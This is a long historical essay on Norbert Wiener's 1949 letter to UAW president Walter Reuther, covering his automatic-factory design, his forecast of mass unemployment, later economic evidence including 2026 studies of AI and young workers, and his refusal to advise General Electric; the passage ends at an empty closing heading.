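# Norbert Wiener's 1949 letter to Walter Reuther on automation and labor

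## The letter of August 1949 and how it came to be written

On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener, professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), about the automatic factory, in which a computer reads instruments and drives the machinery, with few or no production workers. Wiener thought such factories were technically within reach and would cause disastrous unemployment, given how industry was then run. He had refused a large company's request for advice on building the controls and was offering to help the union instead. Four days later Reuther telegraphed that he would like to talk.

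In August 1949 Wiener was 54 and had taught at MIT for thirty years. During the Second World War he and a young engineer, Julian Bigelow, worked on aiming equipment for anti-aircraft guns, according to the guide to his archive, MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener papers* (2021). A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so aiming the gun requires a mathematical prediction of the aircraft's future position from its track so far. Wiener conceded in *Cybernetics* (1948) that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, although the government found other uses for the method. But the work on prediction and on computing machines led him to cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The book drew unexpected public attention, and many strangers began writing to him.

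Reuther was 41, a former apprentice toolmaker whom Ford had dismissed in 1933. He had led the UAW since March 1946. He wanted more than higher pay for his members. Before the United States entered World War II, he had proposed building military aircraft in car plants, and during the 113-day General Motors strike of 1945–46 he demanded that the company give a raise without raising car prices to cover it. Both episodes appear in *UAW President's Office*, the Walter P. Reuther Library's guide to his files.

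In August 1949, though, Reuther's union was bargaining with Ford over a pension of $100 a month, a health programme and a wage increase. In a poll run by the state of Michigan, Ford workers had voted 65,001 to 9,445 to strike if necessary, the UAW (1949) reported in its newspaper, the *United Automobile Worker*. On 21 August, eight days after the date on Wiener's letter, more than 3,000 Ford workers aged sixty or over packed a Detroit school auditorium for a pension rally. By 1 September the talks had gone on for nearly ninety days. Wiener was asking Reuther, who was close to a strike, to attend to a problem that Wiener himself placed ten or twenty years off.

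### The machine Wiener had in mind

The company had asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms. A servomechanism is a control device that uses feedback to hold a machine to a set position, speed or other target. Feedback means measuring the machine's output and using the measurement to correct it. For example, a servomechanism turns a gun turret until its measured angle matches the ordered angle, whereas a motor without feedback might run for three seconds and stop wherever the turret happens to be.

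Had Wiener advised the company, he would have told it to put a computer in the middle of the loop. He described the design in the letter, which libcom.org posted in 2011 as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). Photocells, thermometers and other instruments would send numerical readings to an "inexpensive small scale, high speed computing machine". The computer's numerical output would be converted into the turning of shafts, and "proper sense organs" would measure the shafts' positions and send the measurements back to the computer. He had sketched the same loop in *Cybernetics*, where he compared the fast computer to a central nervous system. He suggested using strain gauges, which measure how far a part stretches or twists under load, as an artificial version of the kinesthetic sense, by which people feel the position and movement of their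 limbs.

Wiener named the car assembly line but gave Reuther no worked example. Tightening a single wheel nut shows how the loop would work. A car rolls into place and interrupts a beam of light, and a photocell signals the computer. The computer, which is programmed to tighten the nut to, say, 75 foot-pounds, sends a number to a motor, which turns a wrench accordingly. A strain gauge on the wrench shaft measures the twisting force, and a counter measures how far the shaft has turned. Both figures go back to the computer, which subtracts the measured force from the target. The motor slows as the difference shrinks and stops when it reaches zero. If the force shoots up after half a turn, when a good nut should need six, the thread has probably crossed, and the computer can be programmed to have the motor back the nut off and start again.

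A man with a power wrench works by feel, but the wrench has already taken over the muscle part of his job. In *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), the second volume of his autobiography, Wiener pointed out that a factory worker with an electric motor or a pneumatic tool already had the physical strength of ten men. The employer was still paying for the sequence of motions and a low level of judgment about when to make them. Wiener's example was a worker pasting labels on tin cans, who has to have the right stack of labels, moisten each one, place it properly and turn to the next can at the right moment. If someone can specify every motion and its cue in advance, a computer with the right instruments can in principle take over the job.

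Wiener called writing those instructions "taping", his word for programming a machine for a particular job. If the next model of car had five nuts to a wheel instead of four, or needed a different tightness, the factory would change the tape and keep the machine. This was a departure from the automatic equipment of the day. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes the machines that cut engine blocks in the late 1940s as single-purpose, with little electronics and almost no feedback control. Wiener called his apparatus "extremely flexible, and susceptible to mass production". The second property depends on the first, because a maker can turn out one standard controller in quantity only if buyers can tape it for different work. He also described taping as highly skilled, so even his factory "without employees" needed somebody to prepare the tapes.

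Wiener was right when he warned Reuther that these ideas were "very much in the air". In November 1946 *Fortune* magazine had published "Machines Without Men", a proposal by two young Canadians, the physicist and writer J. J. Brown and the inventor E. W. Leaver, who had both worked on wartime radar research. Their plan, as Noble summarises it, was close to the one in the letter. It used photocells and thermometers for input, electronic computers such as ENIAC to process the readings, servomotors in a closed feedback loop, and "hand-arm machines" to hold the work. Brown and Leaver were writing for corporate management. They admitted that the automatic factory might set off "waves of temporary unemployment", but they expected retraining, higher wages and a working week of two or three days to solve the problem.

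### Earlier approaches to the unions

Wiener recalled in his autobiography that after the atomic bomb he toyed with suppressing his work on automatic control. He gave the idea up because other people were bound to arrive at the same results, perhaps with less said about the dangers. If he could not stop the technology, he could at least publicise it, and the trade unions seemed the natural place to begin.

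Friends sent Wiener to two union leaders in "the middle forties", the only date he gives. One was "an intellectual counselor" with very little authority over the union people around him, and the other was a high official of the typographers' union. Both were friendly, but neither would or could take his ideas to the members. Wiener's explanation was that unions chose officials straight from the workbench, who were too busy with the technical work of shop stewardship to think about the future of their own craft. English friends had told him the same thing some years before.

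Wiener gave an earlier version of the story in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he signed in Mexico City in November 1947. He wrote that he had reached "one or two persons high up in the C.I.O." (the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the union federation to which the UAW belonged), and that they gave him an intelligent and sympathetic hearing, but nothing came of it. He offered the same explanation as in his autobiography, adding that people with broader training seldom wanted a union career and that the unions did not much want them either.

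The two accounts may describe the same pair of meetings, but Wiener named nobody in either book. A typographers' official is not obviously a person high up in the CIO, and an adviser with little authority is an odd fit too. Wiener mentioned "repeated attempts" in his letter to Reuther, so there may have been more than two conversations. The accounts agree on the outcome. The 1947 account carries more weight because Wiener wrote it within a few years of the events and before Reuther had given him any reason to think better of union leaders.

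The dates make it unclear why Wiener tried again. In the letter he explained that there had since been "a turn-over in personnel among you", and that the present leaders seemed to have risen above "the point of view of the shop". But Reuther had already been president of the UAW for twenty months when Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that the labour movement was totally unprepared for questions of this size. Either Wiener had not been following the UAW, or something changed his mind about it between late 1947 and the summer of 1949, though he did not tell Reuther what. He may not have known the union well, since he addressed the letter to the "Union of Automobile Workers".

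### What the letter contains

The letter is ten paragraphs long. Wiener began by explaining who he was and mentioned *Cybernetics* in case Reuther had come across it. He said he was writing now because "one of the leading industrial corporations" had approached him about servomechanisms. He did not name the company, though General Electric is known to have courted him.

The second paragraph describes the machine's design. The third begins with taping and moves directly to the forecast. Wiener expected the apparatus to lead "undoubtedly" to the factory without employees. He wrote that the resulting unemployment would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up", which put the blame on the machines' owners and left open that other owners might do better. He was much less confident about the timing. A critical situation would arise in "some ten to twenty years" whatever happened,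 though he called this a guess. If a new war drew workers into the armed forces and industry had to replace them quickly, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

In the fourth paragraph Wiener wrote that he did not want to be responsible for such a state of affairs and had therefore "turned down unconditionally" the company's request. He added that refusing was not enough, because it was "merely a question of time" before somebody else gave industry the same obvious advice. In the fifth paragraph he appealed to Reuther and the new union leadership.

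Wiener then proposed that the union form a policy on the replacement of labour by machines "on the level not of energy, but of judgment", and he suggested two. The union could "steal a march upon the existing industrial corporations" by taking part in making the machines and directing the profits to "an organization dedicated to the benefit of labor". Or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed altogether. He offered to back either policy loyally and wanted no money for it.

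Wiener's offer to help with suppression is strange, because less than two years earlier he had written in *Cybernetics* that scientists could not suppress these developments, and that trying would only hand them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He nearly withdrew the offer as he made it, warning Reuther that his own passiveness would not make anybody else passive. Perhaps he thought a large union could hold back what a single professor could not, or perhaps he was being polite and leaving the choice to the people whose jobs were at stake.

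In the seventh and eighth paragraphs, Wiener explained what he would do if Reuther were not interested, which would leave him "in a very difficult position". He did not want to take part in "selling labor down the river", and he repeated an argument from his book that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, has to accept the working conditions of slaves. But standing aside would let the technology pass to people less friendly to the unions. He would therefore probably look for an industrial group with "as liberal and honest a labor policy as possible" and give it his ideas, though he admitted that he knew of no group both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results. His unconditional refusal in the fourth paragraph thus applied to one company's request, not to all work with industry.

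Wiener closed by offering Reuther the relevant chapters of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he expected to publish the following spring. He said he did not expect the union to act on his "momentary say-so". If Reuther showed interest, Wiener would explain the technical and social sides so that the union could judge for itself.

### Where the text survives

MIT holds thirty cubic feet of Wiener's papers. According to the MIT Libraries guide, he exchanged letters with Reuther and met him to discuss unemployment from the automatic factory. The Walter P. Reuther Library at Wayne State University in Detroit holds a single folder of copies of their correspondence from 1949 to 1952, titled *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009). The library also holds 351 linear feet of Reuther's own files. The guide to those files lists automation among the main subjects and refers readers to the Wiener folder, but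 its list of important correspondents does not include him.

MIT has put scans of some of Wiener's letters online, including a folder titled *Correspondence, 1948 January-February*, but no scan of a 1949 folder seems to be available. Anyone who cannot visit the archives therefore depends on a printed text. The usual one is in Noble (1995), *Progress without People*, where the letter and Reuther's telegram make up appendix VI (pp. 161–163). Noble wrote the book as a call for workers to resist new machinery, and the preceding appendix is Lord Byron's speech against the death penalty for machine-breaking. Noble printed no source for Wiener's letter, though he gave sources for the speech.

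The libcom.org transcript differs from Noble's printing in a few words, but none of the differences changes the meaning. For instance, it leaves out the publishers of *Cybernetics* and has "would be" where Noble has "to be" in the sentence about stealing a march. Both versions have a "sic" after "suppression". It most likely marks a typing error rather than an editor's objection to the idea, because the online transcript spells the word with one "s" too few.

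## The forecast that machines replacing judgment would cause mass unemployment

Wiener gave Reuther the forecast in one paragraph of the letter and part of the reason four paragraphs later, in the remark about slave labour. The rest of the reasoning is in his books. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Machines took over muscle work in the first industrial revolution. In a second one, computers with instruments and motors can take over routine judgment too.
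2. Such a machine is economically a slave. Its owner pays for its purchase and upkeep but pays it no wage.
3. Anyone who competes with slaves for work has to accept the terms on which slaves work.
4. Under the existing ownership of industry, employers will install the machines wherever they yield a quick profit.

Wiener concluded that machines replacing human judgment would cause mass unemployment. A labourer who lost his digging job to a steam shovel could still find work that needed eyes and a little judgment, such as pasting labels on cans. If a machine could do that work too, he would lose that option.

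Wiener first published the slave comparison in *Cybernetics*, where he called automatic machinery "a new and most effective collection of mechanical slaves". The passage also appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. In *Cybernetics*, he also made a conditional forecast that, "taking the second revolution as accomplished", the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy.

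Wiener dropped the condition in an essay for the *New York Times*, which had asked him in 1949 what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, explains how the essay was lost. The Sunday editor disliked the first draft, so Wiener rewrote it. In August another editor asked for the first draft again, hoping to combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico by then and gave up because he could not easily get to his office files. Anders Fernstedt, a scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper, found the essay at MIT in December 2012, and MIT has put an eight-page version of *The Machine Age* (1949) online.

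In the excerpts that Markoff published, Wiener wrote that the new machines could make the routine factory employee "not worth hiring at any price". If industry kept valuing people as it did, he wrote, the result would be a revolution "of unmitigated cruelty". He also admitted that nobody could yet say when it would pay to use a machine instead of a person. He left that doubt out of the letter to Reuther, although the forecast depends on the answer.

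Wiener gave the fullest version of this forecast a year later in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". To explain the fourth premise, he argued that industrialists would take what profit there was and let the public "pick up the pieces", as he thought they had done in lumber and mining. The slump might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines, but an individual owner could make his money and get out first.

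In the 1954 edition, Wiener kept the slave argument and the "pleasant joke" line but added a more hopeful ending. He had attended two large meetings with business managers, found many of them alert to the dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". The historian Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, missed the bluntness of the first edition. In 1950 the Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported Wiener's warning of a "decade or more of ruin and despair". That phrase does not appear in the 1954 pages on the consequences.

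### What a fifty-cent machine does to a wage

Wiener estimated computer prices but gave no wage figures. The big computers of the day cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly because each one was a new design. He thought a small standard model, good enough to control a factory, would probably cost a few thousand.

Suppose a machine costs $5,000 and runs for 20,000 hours before it wears out, or 25 cents an hour. Power and repairs add another 25 cents, bringing the total to 50 cents an hour. If the machine works as fast as a worker, no employer has a reason to pay the worker more than 50 cents an hour for that task. A worker who had been earning $1.50 an hour can take a two-thirds pay cut or leave. If the machine's cost later drops to 20 cents an hour, the most he can ask for also drops to 20 cents.

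So far this argument is about pay, but it implies unemployment if there is a floor under wages. If the man cannot live on 50 cents, or a union contract forbids anything below 75, the employer doesn't hire him for that task.

But the worker may be able to do other jobs, and it takes several more assumptions to rule that out. Machines must also do the other jobs within his reach, for less than he can live on. Manufacturers must be able to build enough machines, because if they are scarce, owners will use them where they save the most and leave the rest of the work to people. Cheaper goods must not create enough new demand for work that only people can do to make up for the lost jobs. The change must come faster than people can retrain or move. And the worker must have no share in the machines, since someone who owned a few could live on the income from them.

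Wiener himself undermined the first of these assumptions. He did not expect judgment-replacing machines to come into the corner grocery or garage, where the business was too small to afford them or the work too varied to program. He thought changeable crops and weather would partly protect farm labourers too. A dismissed assembly-line worker might therefore still find a job in a garage, though garage wages would fall if thousands of others sought the same work.

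### The economists' reply

In 1955 Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called fears of automation "just plain silly". He said this the day after Reuther told a congressional committee about an engine-block line where 41 workers did the work of 117. According to Time's *Automation* (1955), Fairless pointed to the telephone industry, where the number of operators had risen by 159,000, or 79%, between 1940 and 1950 even as dial phones spread. The number of accountants had risen 71% despite electronic business machines, and manufacturing employment had grown 73% in fifteen years.

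These figures show that employment can grow while machines spread. They are weaker evidence for Fairless's claim that the machines caused the growth. His comparison began in 1940, when 8.1 million Americans, more than 14% of the labour force, were still out of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*. Much of the increase was recovery from the Depression, and the period also included the Second World War.

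*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the theoretical case against the forecast, which it calls naive, at least with hindsight. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to the post, Wiener relied on one argument that felt strong and did not try hard enough to find out why others did not share his concern. The post borrows an example from the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten hot dogs in ten buns. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers can move to making buns, so that everyone still has work and the same 30 units make fifteen of each.

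The example also shows when this reassurance no longer holds. At the start, a unit of labour produces a third of a hot dog, and after the first improvement it produces half. If machines then make the sausages with no labour at all, all 30 units go into buns, and each unit yields a whole hot dog, less whatever the machine owners charge. Pay can keep rising as long as one necessary task still needs people. But if machines can also make a bun for a tenth of the price of a hot dog, a bun-maker can earn no more than that tenth per bun. Nearly all the output then goes to the machine owners, even though total output may be higher than ever.

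Economists at the French Treasury describe the same two effects in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). AI may replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it may also raise productivity and so increase the demand for labour. Wiener wrote almost entirely about the first effect, while Yudkowsky's example covers only the second.

Several commenters on the LessWrong post defended Wiener. One pointed out that his bleakest sentence assumed the second revolution was complete, and that so far machines had devalued "mostly human limbs". If machines were as capable as a person of average intelligence and cost less than a living wage, the commenter saw no way for the market to restore everyone's job. Another compared workers to horses, which used to be part of the work force and are now mainly kept as pets or eaten. I think the commenters are right about the logic, but their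 defence turns a warning about the 1960s into a statement about machines that did not exist then.

### Wiener's second thoughts

By 1956 Wiener had moved somewhat closer to the economists' view. In his autobiography, he still wrote that any "sudden and uncompensated displacement" of factory labour would be catastrophic. But he also wrote that an automatic factory would need trouble-shooters, skilled craftsmen and programmers, and that unskilled workers could move up into those jobs if the change came gradually.

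He also thought fewer people would want the old jobs. The United States had taken in no large wave of immigrants since soon after the First World War, and the grandchildren of the last wave would not put up with dead-end work. Meanwhile the armed forces were training large numbers of young technicians, and those who could maintain radar sets could learn to maintain a factory. Wiener also used Fairless's example of the telephone exchange, but to show a machine filling a shortage of workers. Automatic switching had come in, he wrote, because the old exchanges were on course to need every girl who graduated from high school.

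He judged that the labour environment for the automatic factory had quite possibly, though not certainly, "come just at the right time", but he had no numbers to support this. Even if all 41 workers remaining on Reuther's engine-block line had become trouble-shooters, another 76 would still have needed work elsewhere. The up-grading plan therefore depends on growth in the rest of the economy, which Fairless was counting on.

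### The dates

In his letter to Reuther, Wiener gave a timescale of ten to twenty years (1959 to 1969), or two years if war sped things up. One LessWrong commenter, who could not find a timescale in Wiener's writing, suspected that if Wiener did expect quick results, he was wrong about the speed of AI rather than about economics.

The Korean War began ten months after the letter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* lists annual rates of 5.3% for 1950, 3.3% for 1951, 3.0% for 1952 and 2.9% for 1953. If Korea was the war Wiener meant, his short-term forecast of mass unemployment was wrong.

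The Korean War was probably not the kind of war Wiener had in mind. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he specified a war "with a major power like Russia" that made heavy demands on the infantry. He was thinking of a crash programme like the one that got radar onto the battlefield in about two years. He left the wording unchanged in the 1954 edition, after the Korean armistice, which suggests that he did not count Korea. The two-year forecast is therefore untested.

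The longer forecast can't be defended in the same way. Unemployment averaged 4.8% from 1959 to 1969 and stayed below 4% from 1966 on. It exceeded the 5.9% of 1949, the year of the letter, only in 1961, when it reached 6.7%. Wiener had used the 1930s for comparison, and the official rate for 1935 was 20.1%. He kept "ten to twenty years" in the 1954 edition, so a reader could generously apply the forecast to 1964–74, but the highest annual rate in that period was 5.9%. The columnist Ronald Bailey wrote in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment "did not occur", and he is right about the period Wiener named.

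Wiener dated the crisis itself in his letter to Reuther, but his forecast in the book was milder. There he dated only the arrival of the tools, which would take ten to twenty years "to come into their own", and he warned that he was no expert on the economics.

### Lost factory jobs and Noble's figures

The unemployment rate is a crude measure of what Wiener feared for car workers, because a man who loses a job on the line and finds one in a shop at half the pay counts as employed. The LessWrong post quotes an account in which more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of the UAW, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s. The quoted passage does not explain how anyone separated automation from other causes. Even a million jobs lost at once would have been only about 1.5% of a labour force of some 70 million, so losses on that scale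 could badly hurt a town or a union local while barely changing the national rate.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. One commenter noted that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. The post's author replied that men were studying and living longer, and that many more wives were earning. These are good reasons for some of the fall, but nobody in the exchange worked out how much.

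Noble looked at the long run and reached the opposite conclusion from Bailey. In *Progress without People* he argued that the catastrophe had already happened, citing Canada's official unemployment rate by decade as evidence. The American column below averages the annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Decade | Canada, from Noble (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 2.7 | – |
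| 1950s | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 1960s | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 1970s | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 1980s | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 1990s | about 11 (to 1994) | 5.8 |

Noble's unemployment series is striking, and the American one rose alongside it for forty years. He added that counting Canadians who had given up looking for work would nearly double the rate, and that a fifth of those in work had only part-time or temporary jobs. But he was writing in the autumn of 1994, and the American trend then reversed. By 2000 unemployment in the United States had fallen to 4.0%, after a decade in which computers had spread into most offices. That should not have happened if automation were behind the steady rise. Starting the series in the 1940s also makes Noble's case look stronger, since that was a decade of war production.

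### The evidence in 2026

Wiener expected the machines to do office work too. He wrote that they would play "no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor", and he described factories where the computer handled accounts and correspondence with hardly any clerks. Generative AI, which produces text and computer code on request, fits his premise about judgment better than anything in the factories of the 1960s.

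Machines replacing judgment have not caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate was low partly because the labour force had shrunk by about 178,000 in a month and by a million in a year. Payrolls fell by 6,000, but manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

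Employment has fallen, however, among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The exposed group therefore stood 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no such gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%.

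The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the task rather than to help with it. Wiener's argument implies roughly this result for routine judgment. The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP records.

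French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI heavily had not cut their total staff noticeably more than other firms.

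The evidence from Canada is less clear. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) of Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment had generally grown from November 2022 to December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting into highly exposed jobs, though workers already in those jobs were not losing or leaving them any faster than other workers.

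This evidence bears on the early part of Wiener's argument, in which employers stop needing people for some routine judgments. It cannot settle the later part, in which those people have nowhere else to go. Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs can mislead, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes an electrician lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second. To test the later part, someone would have to follow the people whom firms did not hire and find out what work they got and what it paid. So far Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the adjustment in the number of jobs rather than in base pay, so fewer young workers are getting jobs in exposed occupations, but those who do are not yet accepting lower pay to compete with machines.

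## The refusal to advise industry

The "leading industrial corporation" that Wiener turned down was probably General Electric (GE). In *Forces of Production*, Noble reports two approaches from GE in the spring of 1949, citing Wiener's correspondence at MIT. Philip Alger, of GE's Industrial Controls Department in Schenectady, New York, visited Wiener to ask for advice on servomechanisms and invited him to give a talk there. In May, Edward Lynch of GE's works in Lynn, Massachusetts, invited him to lecture to control engineers. Wiener refused both men.

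Alger's visit fits the letter well, since it was recent and he wanted advice on servomechanisms, whereas Lynch seems to have wanted only a lecture. But the company in the letter wanted to know "whether to go into the problem of making servo-mechanisms", which would be an odd question from GE, since it already had a department for industrial controls. Wiener may have paraphrased loosely, or GE may have been considering a wider range of products.

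Noble never states that GE was the company, though his order of events suggests it. In his account, GE calls, Wiener refuses and considers keeping silent, two union men disappoint him, and he writes to Reuther. That order can't be right, because Wiener dated the two union contacts to the middle forties and was already describing failed approaches to the unions in November 1947. The case for GE therefore rests on the match between Alger's request and the letter, which makes it likely but not certain that GE was the company.

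### The missile paper

Wiener had publicly refused a company once before. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the January 1947 *Atlantic Monthly*, he answered a research scientist who was working on guided missiles at a large aircraft corporation. The scientist had asked for a copy of a paper Wiener wrote during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organised weapons research. Scientists normally gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act", and he refused to send the paper.

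Wiener knew that his refusal would not keep the paper from the company. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the man to ask there. He called his refusal a protest "pro forma" and was glad that the paper was hard to get, because the request let him raise the moral issue in public. But he also said that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". According to Noble, he also withdrew from two professional meetings with military connections. In October 1945 he had written a letter telling MIT's president that he meant to resign and leave science altogether, but he never sent it.

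Both refusals rest on the principle that a scientist shares responsibility for what people do with the information he gives them. The principle is easier to apply to a weapon with only one use. Wiener thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. If so, refusing to help would prevent no good use, whichever company was asking. But he was exaggerating, since a German guided bomb had sunk an Italian battleship in 1943 and the US Army was already developing a missile to shoot down bombers.

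A control computer can run a car assembly line or an oil refinery, or take over a job that injures people. In his 1956 memoir, Wiener wrote that its social possibilities "for good and for evil" were enormous. He objected to how it would be used under "the present industrial set-up," so he refused to advise the company and offered the same ideas to the union for free.

Wiener also had less left to withhold in 1949, since *Cybernetics* had already sketched the design. A company like GE would still have wanted his advice on whether to invest in the idea and his help adapting the method to a particular factory, which the book could not provide.

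### The dilemma

After refusing, Wiener still faced the dilemma he had described to Reuther. Advising industry and standing aside both seemed wrong to him, and he knew of no company honest and strong enough to trust with his ideas.

To see why both mattered, suppose a small company with a good labour record makes the first controller and sells it only to factories that promise to retrain displaced workers. A bigger company takes one apart, builds its own version and sells it without the promise. Factories that don't want to pay for retraining buy from the bigger company, and the small one must drop its condition or lose the market. A company as large as GE might have kept the market, but Wiener did not trust companies that large to impose the condition.

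Before he decided to go public, Wiener asked himself whether he had a right to personal secrecy like the one governments claimed. He doubted that secrecy about either his own ideas or the bomb could last. He wrote that an army in the field has ciphers meant to last an hour, a day or perhaps a year, but never one it expects to last forever. By that reasoning, a scientist who keeps quiet can gain some time, but this helps only if somebody uses it to prepare.

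Wiener's move from secrecy to publicity was less clear-cut than his memoir suggests. He places it in the aftermath of Hiroshima, but in 1949 he was still withholding advice from a company, and he told Reuther he would support suppressing the ideas completely if the union wanted that.

### Would others have done the work anyway?

The obvious objection to Wiener's refusal is that it achieves nothing if somebody else will do the work, and he more or less granted that somebody would. GE did not need him to learn that the automatic factory was possible, because the magazine proposal "Machines Without Men" had appeared almost three years before his letter. Noble describes the proposal as quite influential among technical people in industry, and it counted over ten thousand American manufacturers of the kinds of device it required.

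Better evidence for the objection came from MIT itself. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, wanted to build a milling machine that would cut the curved surfaces of aircraft wings from instructions on punched cards. Noble dates Parsons's $200,000 Air Force contract to 15 June 1949. By July Parsons had a working agreement with MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory. So engineers at Wiener's own institution had already agreed to help automate machine tools when he wrote to Reuther on 13 August, though he did not mention the project in the letter.

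Over the next few months the engineers turned Parsons's fairly simple machine into something close to Wiener's. Punched tape would carry the instructions, motors would move the table that held the metal, and instruments would measure the table's position and report it for comparison with the command. The main difference was that a large computer would help prepare the tape beforehand, whereas Wiener wanted a small one in the feedback loop while the machine ran. MIT had built its first machine by 1951. Parsons had originally hoped to do without the human operator, whose errors limited the accuracy of his parts. In 1950 Reuther's union organised Parsons's plant in Traverse City.

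The same project also shows how much one adviser can matter. At first the MIT engineers planned to specify every point on the cutting tool's path by its absolute coordinates. Jay Forrester, who ran MIT's Whirlwind computer project, told them this would require a controller bigger than Whirlwind. He suggested recording each point as a distance from the previous one, which took far less memory. Noble thinks the design would never have got past the planning stage without him.

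If Forrester had refused, the Air Force might have waited much longer for its machine. When one person refuses a job, someone else is very likely to do it within twenty years, but much less likely to within two. Wiener's refusal could therefore have delayed GE, though there is no evidence that it did.

### Reasons to refuse anyway

Even if Wiener's refusal delayed nothing, he still had the reason he gave Reuther, which was that he did not want to be personally responsible. A locksmith who won't open a house for a burglar is right to refuse, even if the burglar finds another locksmith. But refusing doesn't help the people in the house, and Wiener knew that his own refusal would not protect the car workers.

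Refusing can also encourage others to refuse. The missile letter could have done this, because Wiener published it and asked other scientists to decide for themselves. It does not seem to have changed much at MIT, which came to receive over 90 percent of its research support from the Department of Defense. Noble writes that Wiener's colleagues still admired him but dismissed his social writings as amateur "philosophizing", and that some took them as a sign of approaching senility. The 1949 refusal was even less likely to influence others, because Wiener reported it in a private letter and did not name the company.

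The refusal made more sense as a reason for the union to trust him. Reuther would have had good reason to doubt a GE consultant who offered to help his members deal with GE's machines. The company might also have asked for confidentiality, which would have limited what Wiener could tell the union. Wiener avoided both problems by refusing the company and asking the union for no money. But he didn't name the company, so Reuther had only his word that he had refused.

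### Private advice and public talks

Wiener did speak to industry. He recalled addressing the Society for the Advancement of Management in "the winter of 1949" and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in December 1952. If the first talk took place early in 1949, he lectured to managers just before refusing to lecture at GE, which would make the refusal look like a change of mind.

The talk was probably later than that. TIME reported on a dinner of the management society in Manhattan where Wiener was guest of honour and, as in the memoir, a vice president of Remington Rand also spoke. The vice president described the UNIVAC computer as his company's product, but Remington Rand bought the firm that was developing it only in early 1950. Unless Wiener spoke to the society twice, he misremembered the date, and the talk came at least several months after his letter to Reuther.

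It is still fair to ask why he would lecture to a room full of managers but not to GE's engineers. He did not reserve the technical material for the union. At the dinner, where GE could have sent someone to listen, he briefly described the mathematical and electronic tools behind modern control mechanisms before giving his warning.

A lecture at Lynn would have given one company technical help, with no outsider there to ask about layoffs. The discussion at the dinner, by contrast, reached the public through TIME. The managers there heard Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, estimate that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years, and the Remington Rand man reply that people had always accepted new tools gradually.

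Wiener wrote that by 1952 the audience was much larger and far more aware of the social problem. The engineers discussed how to retrain workers in repetitive jobs as trouble-shooters and what people would do with more leisure. But this is his own impression of the meeting, and he named no company that changed its plans.

Wiener could explain the automatic factory in public and still be consistent if his rule was only to give no private help to a company he did not trust. But he told Reuther that he did not want to be responsible, which comes close to a rule against contributing to the automatic factory at all. He broke that broader rule when he explained the technology in public, because doing so made him partly responsible. Presumably he thought the warning would do more good than the explanation did harm.

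### How later writers use the refusal

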